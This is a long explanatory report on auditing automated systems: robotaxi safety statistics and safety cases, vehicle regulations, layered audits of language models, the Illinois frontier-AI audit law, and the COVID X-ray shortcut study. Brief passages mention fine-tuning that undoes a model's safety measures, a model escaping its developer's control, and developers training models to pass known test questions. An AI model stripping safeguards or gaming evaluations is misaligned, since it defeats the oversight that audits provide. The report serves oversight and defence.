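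Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, made their own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They thought this was certain or possible in only 22% of the crashes.

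On that basis Waymo had 64 crashes, and its crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. In San Francisco, its rate was only 35% lower. In Austin, it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Deciding which crashes to count was subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why fewer of the crashes injured anyone.

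Waymo had no reported fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or new locations. They could not compare Waymo's competitors with human drivers because those companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, and no national rule requires them to. One competitor, Cruise, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

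### Does a software update reset the count?

The 3/n bound assumes the car stays the same. Waymo's totals combine every software release, partly because splitting them by release would leave too few miles for each. Combining them is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far, but an auditor usually needs to know about the version the company wants to release next.

Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every 13 weeks. Each version drives 65 million miles. If there are no deaths in those miles, the bound for that version is about 4.6 deaths per 100 million miles, four times the benchmark that Kalra and Paddock used. The company would replace each version long before anyone could show from that version's record that it was as safe as a human driver.

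Starting again from zero after every update is too strict, since correcting the map of one car park has almost no bearing on how the car brakes. But small changes can be lethal. Davis and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose control software Boeing updated and deployed without adequate review. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A fault could also appear in every car in a self-driving fleet at once, whereas human drivers rarely all start making the same mistake at the same time.

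What an auditor can conclude from safe miles also depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this objection to the RAND analysis. Developers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, so its mileage is not the only evidence of its safety. Suppose a new version is either very safe, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or dangerous, with 5. After 65 million miles without a death, an auditor who initially thought there was a 10% chance that it was dangerous should lower that to about 0.5%. One who started at 50% should lower it to about 4%. The auditor therefore needs good evidence from before the release, and a way to judge how much of it still applies after an update.

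### The safety case

Developers organise this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The main claim might be that a driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix. The developer divides this into smaller claims about particular hazards until each is narrow enough to test, and explains why the smaller claims together justify the main one. Waymo describes a similar process for its own safety case, in which it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before it deploys a new configuration.

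The stated environment, called the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the car may drive, such as the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A narrow domain makes the case easier to prove. A company that excludes snow doesn't need evidence that its cars can drive in it, but does need evidence that they will detect snowfall and stop somewhere safe. If the company later adds motorways, the auditor has to check which of the old claims were true only at city speeds.

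Consider the claim that a car driving at 40 miles per hour at night will detect a pedestrian in time to stop. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes fairly hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres. On a wet road, where it might manage only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 49 metres. The developer might therefore set the required detection distance at 50 metres and divide the claim into four parts:

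| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors pick up a person 50 metres away in the dark | Track tests with dummies in light and dark clothing | Real sensors get dirty, and dummies may reflect signals differently from people |
| The software recognises the person as someone who may step into the road | Night recordings that the developer did not use in training | The recordings contain few wheelchair users or people pushing bicycles |
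| The car brakes in time | Simulations, with a sample repeated on a track | The simulator overestimates the grip of a wet road |
| The car stops driving when it can't see far enough | Logs from fog and heavy rain | The car relies on the same sensors to notice that they are failing |

The auditor can apply the 3/n bound here too. If the car detects pedestrians in time in all 1,000 night-time tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects them late less than 0.3% of the time in conditions like those tested. A developer can run that many tests in weeks, a big advantage over counting deaths. But 0.3% may be far too high. A fleet that met 10,000 pedestrians a night could detect up to 30 of them late, so the developer would need many more tests or a second safeguard.

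Extra sensors might help show that a self-driving car is safe enough. If a camera and a laser sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But fog can blind both sensors at once, so the auditor should look for tests in fog before accepting that figure.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows why the second row of the table matters. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road near Phoenix. According to Brookings, the car's software first failed to identify her, then classified her as a vehicle and later as a bicycle, and could not predict her path. The car's automatic braking was also disengaged. The sensors had detected her, so the car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected something in the road.

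Once the auditor has raised a doubt, the developer can answer it with new evidence, change the car or narrow the conditions it drives in. If the car can't see 50 metres in fog, the developer could keep it off the road in fog or make it drive more slowly. The safety case should record which option the developer chose and why, so that the next auditor can check whether an update has reopened the question.

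Evidence about deaths can also come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation is useful for testing situations too rare to wait for. However, Waymo did the study itself, and the crashes all began with human mistakes, so the study couldn't test for mistakes that only software would make.

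### What the independent assessor does

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is based on the safety case. It lists the subjects a safety case must cover, including the operational design domain, the sensors, the machine learning, maintenance and the people around the car, and calls for an independent assessor to examine the result. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles.

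The assessor has to establish whether the developer has covered these subjects, whether the argument makes sense and whether the evidence supports it. In the pedestrian example, it would be easy to confirm that the track-test report exists, but the assessor would also need to ask what the dummies were wearing, whether the car on the track had the same software as the car on sale, and why the developer thought 50 metres was enough. This requires someone who understands sensors and braking as well as auditing.

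The public can therefore learn from a favorable assessment that a competent outsider found the safety argument sound, but not how many people the car will kill. Two companies could both meet the standard with quite different levels of risk.

### The United Nations rules

Governments have adopted a similar approach. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two sets of rules because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones.

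Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own law, and Canada, for example, still has to write it into domestic regulation.

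The rules require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to find and control risks from design until the last car leaves the road. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that its simulators are credible. After release it must monitor the cars and report on their performance, and each car must record safety data. A co-chair explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass or fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports.

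This makes sense for a car that has to handle situations nobody listed in advance. It also avoids the weakness that Volkswagen exploited, since there is no fixed test for a company to tune its cars to. But much depends on the assessor's judgement. The car must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, but the rules don't quantify that standard. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* tells manufacturers to explain how they define such a driver, without presuming that any one approach is better than the others.

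A manufacturer could therefore choose an easy comparison. Waymo compares its published crash rates with those of average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. Before release, it also tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, which seems much closer to "competent and careful". An auditor should insist on a comparison like the second.

The treaty behind Regulation 185 also provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements would apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad, the United Kingdom's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting it. Mutual recognition avoids dozens of repeated assessments, but a manufacturer could use one lenient authority to get a weak safety case accepted in many countries,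 much as hiring-software vendors might look for a lenient auditor. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to harmonise the audits of safety management systems, and also proposed an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

The rules also bar cars that modify themselves by learning while they drive, so the software an authority assessed cannot change without the manufacturer's knowledge. The manufacturer can still send out updates, and regulators must then decide, as with medical software, which changes need a fresh assessment.

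### Europe and the United States

The EU already approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last consolidated in March 2026. Before a vehicle goes on sale, the approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management system and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must then report on safety while the vehicles are in service.

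The United States relies far more on evidence collected after deployment. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to approve a safety case first. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold so that companies no longer have to report most trivial scrapes, which should make comparisons with human drivers easier. But companies still don't have to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

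Reporting depends on companies telling the truth. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 after the company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. An auditor should therefore check a sample of in-service reports against the car's recordings and police records.

### Does a safety case invite wishful thinking?

Critics, including the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that has to show its car is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may give little thought to evidence that it isn't. A safety case can therefore run to hundreds of pages, all of them accurate, and still omit a test that the car would have failed.

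In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A robotaxi company with a good record over a hundred million miles could easily make the same assumption.

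Engineers have proposed several safeguards. One requires the developer to write down the doubts that could defeat each claim, as in the last column of the pedestrian table, and answer them in the safety case. Another gives a separate team the job of arguing that the car is unsafe, with enough time and access to run its own tests. Setting the acceptance criteria before testing also helps, as it does in other audits.

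Outside assessors are the most obvious safeguard. Davis and colleagues describe aerospace audits as combining independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the level where a fault could occur. The level of testing would have mattered for the Uber car, because its sensors and brakes could have passed separate tests. Only a test of the whole car would have shown that it didn't stop for a woman pushing a bicycle. An outside assessor who sees only documents the developer selected can still inherit the developer's bias, so the assessor should be able to choose some of the tests.

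The best protection is probably to include in the safety case a prediction that the company can soon check. Suppose the prediction for the night-time claim is that a car will brake late for a pedestrian no more than once in a million miles. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week should average at most about five late stops a week. If it records 15 in a week, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the company has good reason to restrict night driving and reopen the case before anyone dies. The company has to agree to that trigger before release, when it doesn't know whether its cars will set it off.

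## What can be audited when a model has no single use?

A robotaxi company can list the roads, speeds and weather its cars must handle, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can't do the same for its model. One customer uses it to summarise patient notes and another to draft contracts, and the developer may know very little about either use.

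An auditor has little basis for setting a threshold for a general-purpose model. An error rate describes how a system performs on a particular population, and such a model has no particular population. It isn't designed to detect any one condition, so it has no base rate. The harm from an error also depends on the use, since an invented date does no harm in a short story but could be serious in a witness statement.

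Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, suggest testing a model on many possible uses and combining the results with weights. The choice of weights can then decide which model looks better, as in this invented comparison:

| | Medical notes | Contracts | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% weight on medical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 90% |
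| Model B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Choosing the weights amounts to choosing a use. A hospital should ignore both averages and look at the medical column.

General tests also tend to include few questions on each subject. TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model gives true answers, has 817 questions in 38 domains, or about 21 per domain. If a model answered 20 of 21 health questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 77% to 99%. Mökander and colleagues warn that a strong score does not mean a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

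Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors can examine both the model and the products that companies build with it, and that developers are better placed to deal with some risks. A hospital, for example, can't fix a model's training data, and it would be wasteful for a thousand hospitals to discover the same fault separately.

### The three layers

Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit. Outside auditors would conduct all of them, with the developer's cooperation.

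A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews how the developer manages quality and risk, records how it built the model, and establishes who is responsible if something goes wrong. The auditor needs access to documents, staff and training data.

A model audit tests the model before release, without any one product in mind. Mökander and colleagues suggest examining at least its performance, robustness and truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract personal data from it. The auditor needs access to the model's internals and training data, and even then can't test everything a large model might do.

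An application audit examines a product that uses the model. The auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended, then studies how the product affects people, both before and after release. The auditor usually needs only to send inputs and read the outputs.

Each audit should use the results of the others. If the model audit finds a weakness, the application auditor checks whether the product's designers have dealt with it. Error logs from the product go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks whether anyone there acts on them. Different firms can do the three audits, since few have experts in corporate governance, machine learning and medicine.

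Mökander and colleagues would make the first two audits compulsory for developers and use application audits more selectively. This is awkward for a hospital, because only an application audit examines what happens to its patients. They suggest adding application audits to the existing approval process for medical devices, which would help if the hospital's product counts as a medical device.

### A hospital that summarises patient notes

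Suppose a hospital buys software that uses a general-purpose model to turn long patient notes into a one-page summary for the next doctor on shift. Each audit could find a fault that the other two would probably miss:

| Audit | What the auditor does | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Reads release records and interviews support staff | The developer replaces the model without telling customers, and nobody reads their complaints |
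| Model | Hides facts at different points in long documents and asks the model to find them | The model often misses facts in the middle of very long documents |
| Application | Has doctors compare 300 summaries with the full notes | The one-page limit often cuts off the patient's allergies |

The model auditor wouldn't find the missing allergies, because they result from the one-page limit that the product's designers chose. The doctors might not notice the trouble with long documents if few of the 300 patients had long records. Neither the auditor nor the doctors would learn that the developer could replace the model next month.

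Some faults escape all three audits. Davis and colleagues give the example of a language model whose patient summaries feed into a second system that predicts clinical risk. Suppose the hospital has connected its summary software to another vendor's program, which predicts that certain patients are about to deteriorate. In the vendor's tests on full notes, the program caught 90% of the patients who deteriorated. The doctors who checked the summaries accepted the omission of details that a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as mild confusion, but the program can't observe the patient. If the summaries omit such a detail for a fifth of the patients who deteriorate, and the program catches only half of that group, it will catch 82% overall. The share it misses rises from 10% to 18%, although both products passed their audits.

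An application auditor could find this fault by testing the two products together, but each vendor would probably ask for an audit of its own product only. The hospital knows the products are connected, so it would have to ask for the joint test. Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits for organisations that build on general-purpose models, but thought them impractical because there are so many of these organisations. Hospitals could reasonably be an exception, since they already face inspections.

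### How often do audits cover the joined-up system?

Aerospace engineers have audited how the parts of an aircraft work together since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues call this a system integration audit. The 58 documents in their review, chosen from 4,259, describe equivalents for AI. Fewer than 30% covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Even in those, the company that made the model and the company that built on it rarely worked together to trace faults from one to the other. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal.

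Few of the audits checked for faults specific to integration. About 10% examined whether connected parts were compatible, and 7% examined whether someone had clear authority over decisions. Some documents treated a test of the model as a test of the whole system. For example, one claimed to audit systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity.

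The figure of 58 out of 4,259 makes these audits look rarer than they are, because the total includes 1,443 duplicates and documents about using AI to audit something else. The searches ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so they missed later work and any audits companies kept private. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers write about than of what auditors do. But Davis and colleagues also cite a separate study that found over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

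Integration can also fail when every output is correct. Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, and its only recourse was an online form. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts. An accuracy test would not have revealed this risk. An auditor at the hospital should ask what the doctors would do if the summaries suddenly stopped.

### Auditing the whole developer

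Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine everything a frontier developer does that affects safety or security. They define frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

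The case for such a broad audit is that a company's most visible product may also be its safest. A company might control its public chatbot carefully while its own staff use a version with fewer safeguards. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could also run it without the public service's filters. The auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

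The four levels of assurance mentioned earlier, which Brundage and colleagues call AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, tell a reader how much to conclude from a favourable report:

| Level | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing found no sign of a particular danger | Staff may not follow the documents, or better testers might find the danger |
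| AAL-2 | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release rules | The auditor may not have sampled the worst system, or the company may be hiding something |
| AAL-3 | The company has not secretly trained another large model | The company may have tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to evade them | The company may have found a method of evasion that nobody anticipated |

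The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, which need not be favourable. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible. If a company advertises an AAL-2 audit, its customers know roughly how thorough the audit was, but they still need to read the findings.

Kim and colleagues rate each stage of an AI system's life from 1 to 4, with a rating that covers both access and quality. The weakest stage limits the overall rating. If the auditor doesn't get enough access to assess one stage, the whole system gets a 1. Excellent laboratory results for the hospital's summary software could not make up for an unexamined launch.

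Most current work is nearer the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' scale. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the lowest level as similar to the external evaluations that AI companies already use. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, at roughly $1 million or more per audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the most expansive audit scope in the existing literature. It also notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

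### What Illinois requires auditors to check

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify (Capitol News Illinois). The two laws and California's are otherwise similar. All three require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

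The audits begin in January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, and must follow it. The subjects include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
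- how it reduces those risks and judges whether it has done enough
- how it protects model weights from theft
- how it responds to serious incidents
- how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. The audit also covers related duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model and not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

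The company must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may make them read it on site and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. California has separately passed laws to register AI auditors and develop standards for them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

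These are useful powers, but the company chooses its own thresholds. A company that set very generous thresholds could comply by publishing and following them, much as a vendor can under ISO/IEC 42001. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, is more demanding. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable when it is enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would find it much harder to measure those benefits or that risk than to check whether a company followed its own rules.

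### Why a hospital or court needs a separate audit

The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

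Suppose 500 hospitals each use the same software to produce 200 summaries a day, and one summary in 10,000 omits a serious allergy. The software would then produce ten dangerous summaries a day. Even if more than 50 patients died over a year, the developer could still receive an audit report with no adverse findings, because the deaths would not have occurred in a single incident and omitting an allergy is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

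A court would be in the same position if it used the model to summarise case files. If a summary reported an allegation as a conviction, a judge might keep someone in jail who should have been released. Tests of whether the model can help build a weapon would not measure how often it makes this error.

An audit of the developer is still somewhat useful to a hospital. A company that ignores its own policy on weapons may well be careless about other things, and good security makes it harder for an outsider to tamper with the model. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is also broader than the Illinois law, since it covers failures such as false medical information. But an audit of the developer can't show how often the software omits allergies from this hospital's notes. Auditors looking for catastrophic risks are probably right to leave allergy lists to someone else, as long as someone else checks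 them.

### Agents and continuous assurance

An AI agent is a model that can take actions through other software. Suppose the hospital lets its summary software order tests, message patients and update records. The auditor now has to judge what the software does as well as what it writes. If it has ten tools and a task takes five steps, it could use them in 100,000 sequences. Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time, assuming errors are unrelated and nobody corrects them.

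Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that occasional audits based on documents can't keep up with agents, which can behave differently each time and start new copies of themselves. They compared 13 auditing frameworks and found that these lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require.

Their alternative, continuous assurance, borrows from computer security, where companies constantly check that their defences work. An organisation breaks each legal duty into specific claims, connects each claim to a safeguard, and keeps testing the safeguard automatically. A failed test counts against the claim, and then against the system as a whole.

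In the hospital, one claim might be that the agent cannot order a drug for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. The safeguard is a program that blocks such orders. Every hour, the hospital could submit a forbidden order for a fictional patient and check that the program blocks it. If an update disabled the program, the hospital would find out within an hour, while with a yearly audit it might not find out for months.

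Lupo and colleagues tried their approach on paper by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They also rated it "posture-ready", meaning suitable for continuous assurance, on a benchmark they designed. Neither exercise shows that organisations using the approach catch more faults.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining continuous monitoring with ordinary audits. Auditors would review slow-changing features, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor day-to-day changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would no longer be valid if they changed materially. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If every minor adjustment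 suspended the certificate, hospitals would soon ignore it.

Monitoring will also produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare, as on the telephone triage line. The hospital could block the riskiest actions automatically and have staff review the others, but it would need to count the necessary actions it blocked.

A monitor that checks actions also can't flag a test that the agent should have ordered but didn't. To find these omissions, the hospital still needs doctors to read a sample of complete patient records from time to time.

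## Why does an auditor need to understand how the system works?

By reading a sample of patient records, doctors can estimate how often a hospital's software makes mistakes on similar patients. But the hospital will also use the software on next year's patients, some of whom will be unlike anyone the doctors checked. Whether the estimate applies to those patients depends on why the software gets its answers right.

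### The argument from untested cases

Suppose a triage program takes 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether they have a fever. There are 1,048,576 combinations, so a test on 1,000 patients covers less than 0.1% of them. Software that reads X-rays or free text has far more possible inputs.

A small sample can still be informative, since pollsters learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand. If the program makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen patients, the 3/n bound used for self-driving cars puts its error rate below 0.3%. But the bound applies only to the population the sample came from, and it limits only the average error rate, so the program could still fail every patient with some rare combination of symptoms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that no finite number of queries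 can guarantee how a system will behave unless the auditor also assumes something about it.

An invented example shows how an assumption can fail. A city hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mostly for its sickest patients, and the machine prints "PORTABLE" on each image. The word appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. A program that looked only for that word would have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity without using any information about the lungs. At a rural hospital that uses portable machines for half of all patients, whether or not they have pneumonia, the program would do no better than chance.

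A program that did examine the lungs could have the same scores at the city hospital. An auditor who saw only the scores couldn't tell the two programs apart, but one who knew how they worked could predict which would fail at the rural hospital. Testing both programs there would also expose the bad one, unless the rural hospital used its portable machines the same way the city hospital did. In that case the bad program would pass both tests, then start failing when either hospital bought more portable machines.

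### COVID-19 and the markers on the X-rays

Real programs have worked much like this. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that AI could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way and investigated what the models had learned.

The training data resembled the earlier teams' data. The COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the other images came from a collection of about 112,000 X-rays from one American hospital. A model could therefore use any difference between the two collections, medical or not, to identify the COVID-19 images.

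The models did very well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. Those models did well on Spanish images but badly on images from elsewhere.

The researchers checked two other possible causes of the drop. One was that complex models might pick up quirks that simpler ones ignore, but simpler models had the same gap. The other was that some X-rays of the Spanish patients with COVID-19 might have shown no sign of the disease, because laboratory tests had identified those patients. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted such signs.

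The researchers next made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer. The method gradually blends a reference image into the patient's X-ray and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel as it does so. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the collections.

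Another technique used a pair of neural networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive ones into negative ones. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed markers too. The COVID-19 models reliably changed their answers on the altered images, so they were probably using many of the features the networks had altered.

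The researchers tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. On the negative image, only four of these patches had a bigger effect than the marker, and on the positive image, none did.

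Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, which is the most worrying finding for auditors. Neural networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, even on images from elsewhere. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model could score better at both by detecting sex. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease, and that testing on outside data may not be enough to detect this.

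These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The study is much better evidence that a model's good test results can mislead than that anyone got the wrong treatment.

Knowing which parts of an image a model uses does not settle whether it should use them. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also used saliency maps and found both medical signs and possible shortcuts, such as heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes. It counted the heart's outline as clinically relevant, but DeGrave and colleagues treated it as a probable shortcut because radiologists don't routinely use it to assess COVID-19. A group of radiologists might resolve this disagreement,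 but another saliency map wouldn't. The radiologists could also say whether a breathing tube is a useful clue or only shows that doctors already know the patient is very ill.

### What each kind of access allows

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | A question it can answer about X-ray software |
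|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send in inputs and read the outputs | How often is it wrong on these patients? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close was it to giving the other answer? |
| White-box | See all the model's internals and retrain it | Which parts of the image influenced the answer? |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, documents and internal test results | Did the images of ill and healthy patients come from different places? |

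Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds of access, so an auditor could have all the documents but no way to run the model, or the reverse.

DeGrave and colleagues needed more than one kind of access. Black-box access is enough to test the software at a new hospital, and to swap the markers if the software reports a probability. Their saliency maps required white-box access. An auditor with only black-box access could have run the marker test, but would first have had to guess that markers mattered, out of hundreds of things that might. The training data would have given a strong hint, because anyone who saw that all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another would have known to look for differences between the collections.

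White-box access also makes it easier to search for failures. In attack-based testing, an auditor looks for inputs that make a system misbehave. Without white-box access, the auditor has to try variations and see what happens, but with it, the auditor can often calculate which small changes to an input would push the system towards a failure, which makes the search far more efficient. The two approaches tend to find different failures, so Casper and colleagues recommend combining them. A powerful search that finds no failures is also better evidence that there are none than a weak search would be.

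An auditor who can retrain a model can check whether the developer removed a harmful ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. This check matters most if customers can retrain the model or somebody could steal it, and less for a hospital that buys locked X-ray software.

White-box access might even provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who can only ask questions can only collect examples in which the chatbot doesn't do this. It would be stronger evidence if nothing inside the model distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, although methods for reading a large model's internals are still unreliable.

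Outside-the-box access often helps in more ordinary ways. An auditor who has read the developer's test results can test something else, and working code can save weeks of setup. Researchers examining widely used training datasets have found child-abuse material in them, which questioning a finished model might never have revealed. Documents can also show whether a developer knew about a fault and what it did next.

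Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, so they had a professional interest in auditors getting more access, though most of their argument rests on published technical work. They wrote mainly about what auditors could do with more access and did not measure how many extra faults auditors find in practice. It would be useful to test this by giving several teams the same faulty system with different levels of access.

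### Can auditors look inside without leaking secrets?

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or the methods behind it. Casper and colleagues describe three protections. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let auditors run their analyses remotely, without copying it. It can bring auditors into a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules can also penalize leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Remote access is the hardest to design, because an auditor who can request enough internal measurements may be able to reconstruct the model.

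*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators may also need to hide their test questions from the developer. A developer that saw the questions could train the model to answer them, and the score would then mean very little.

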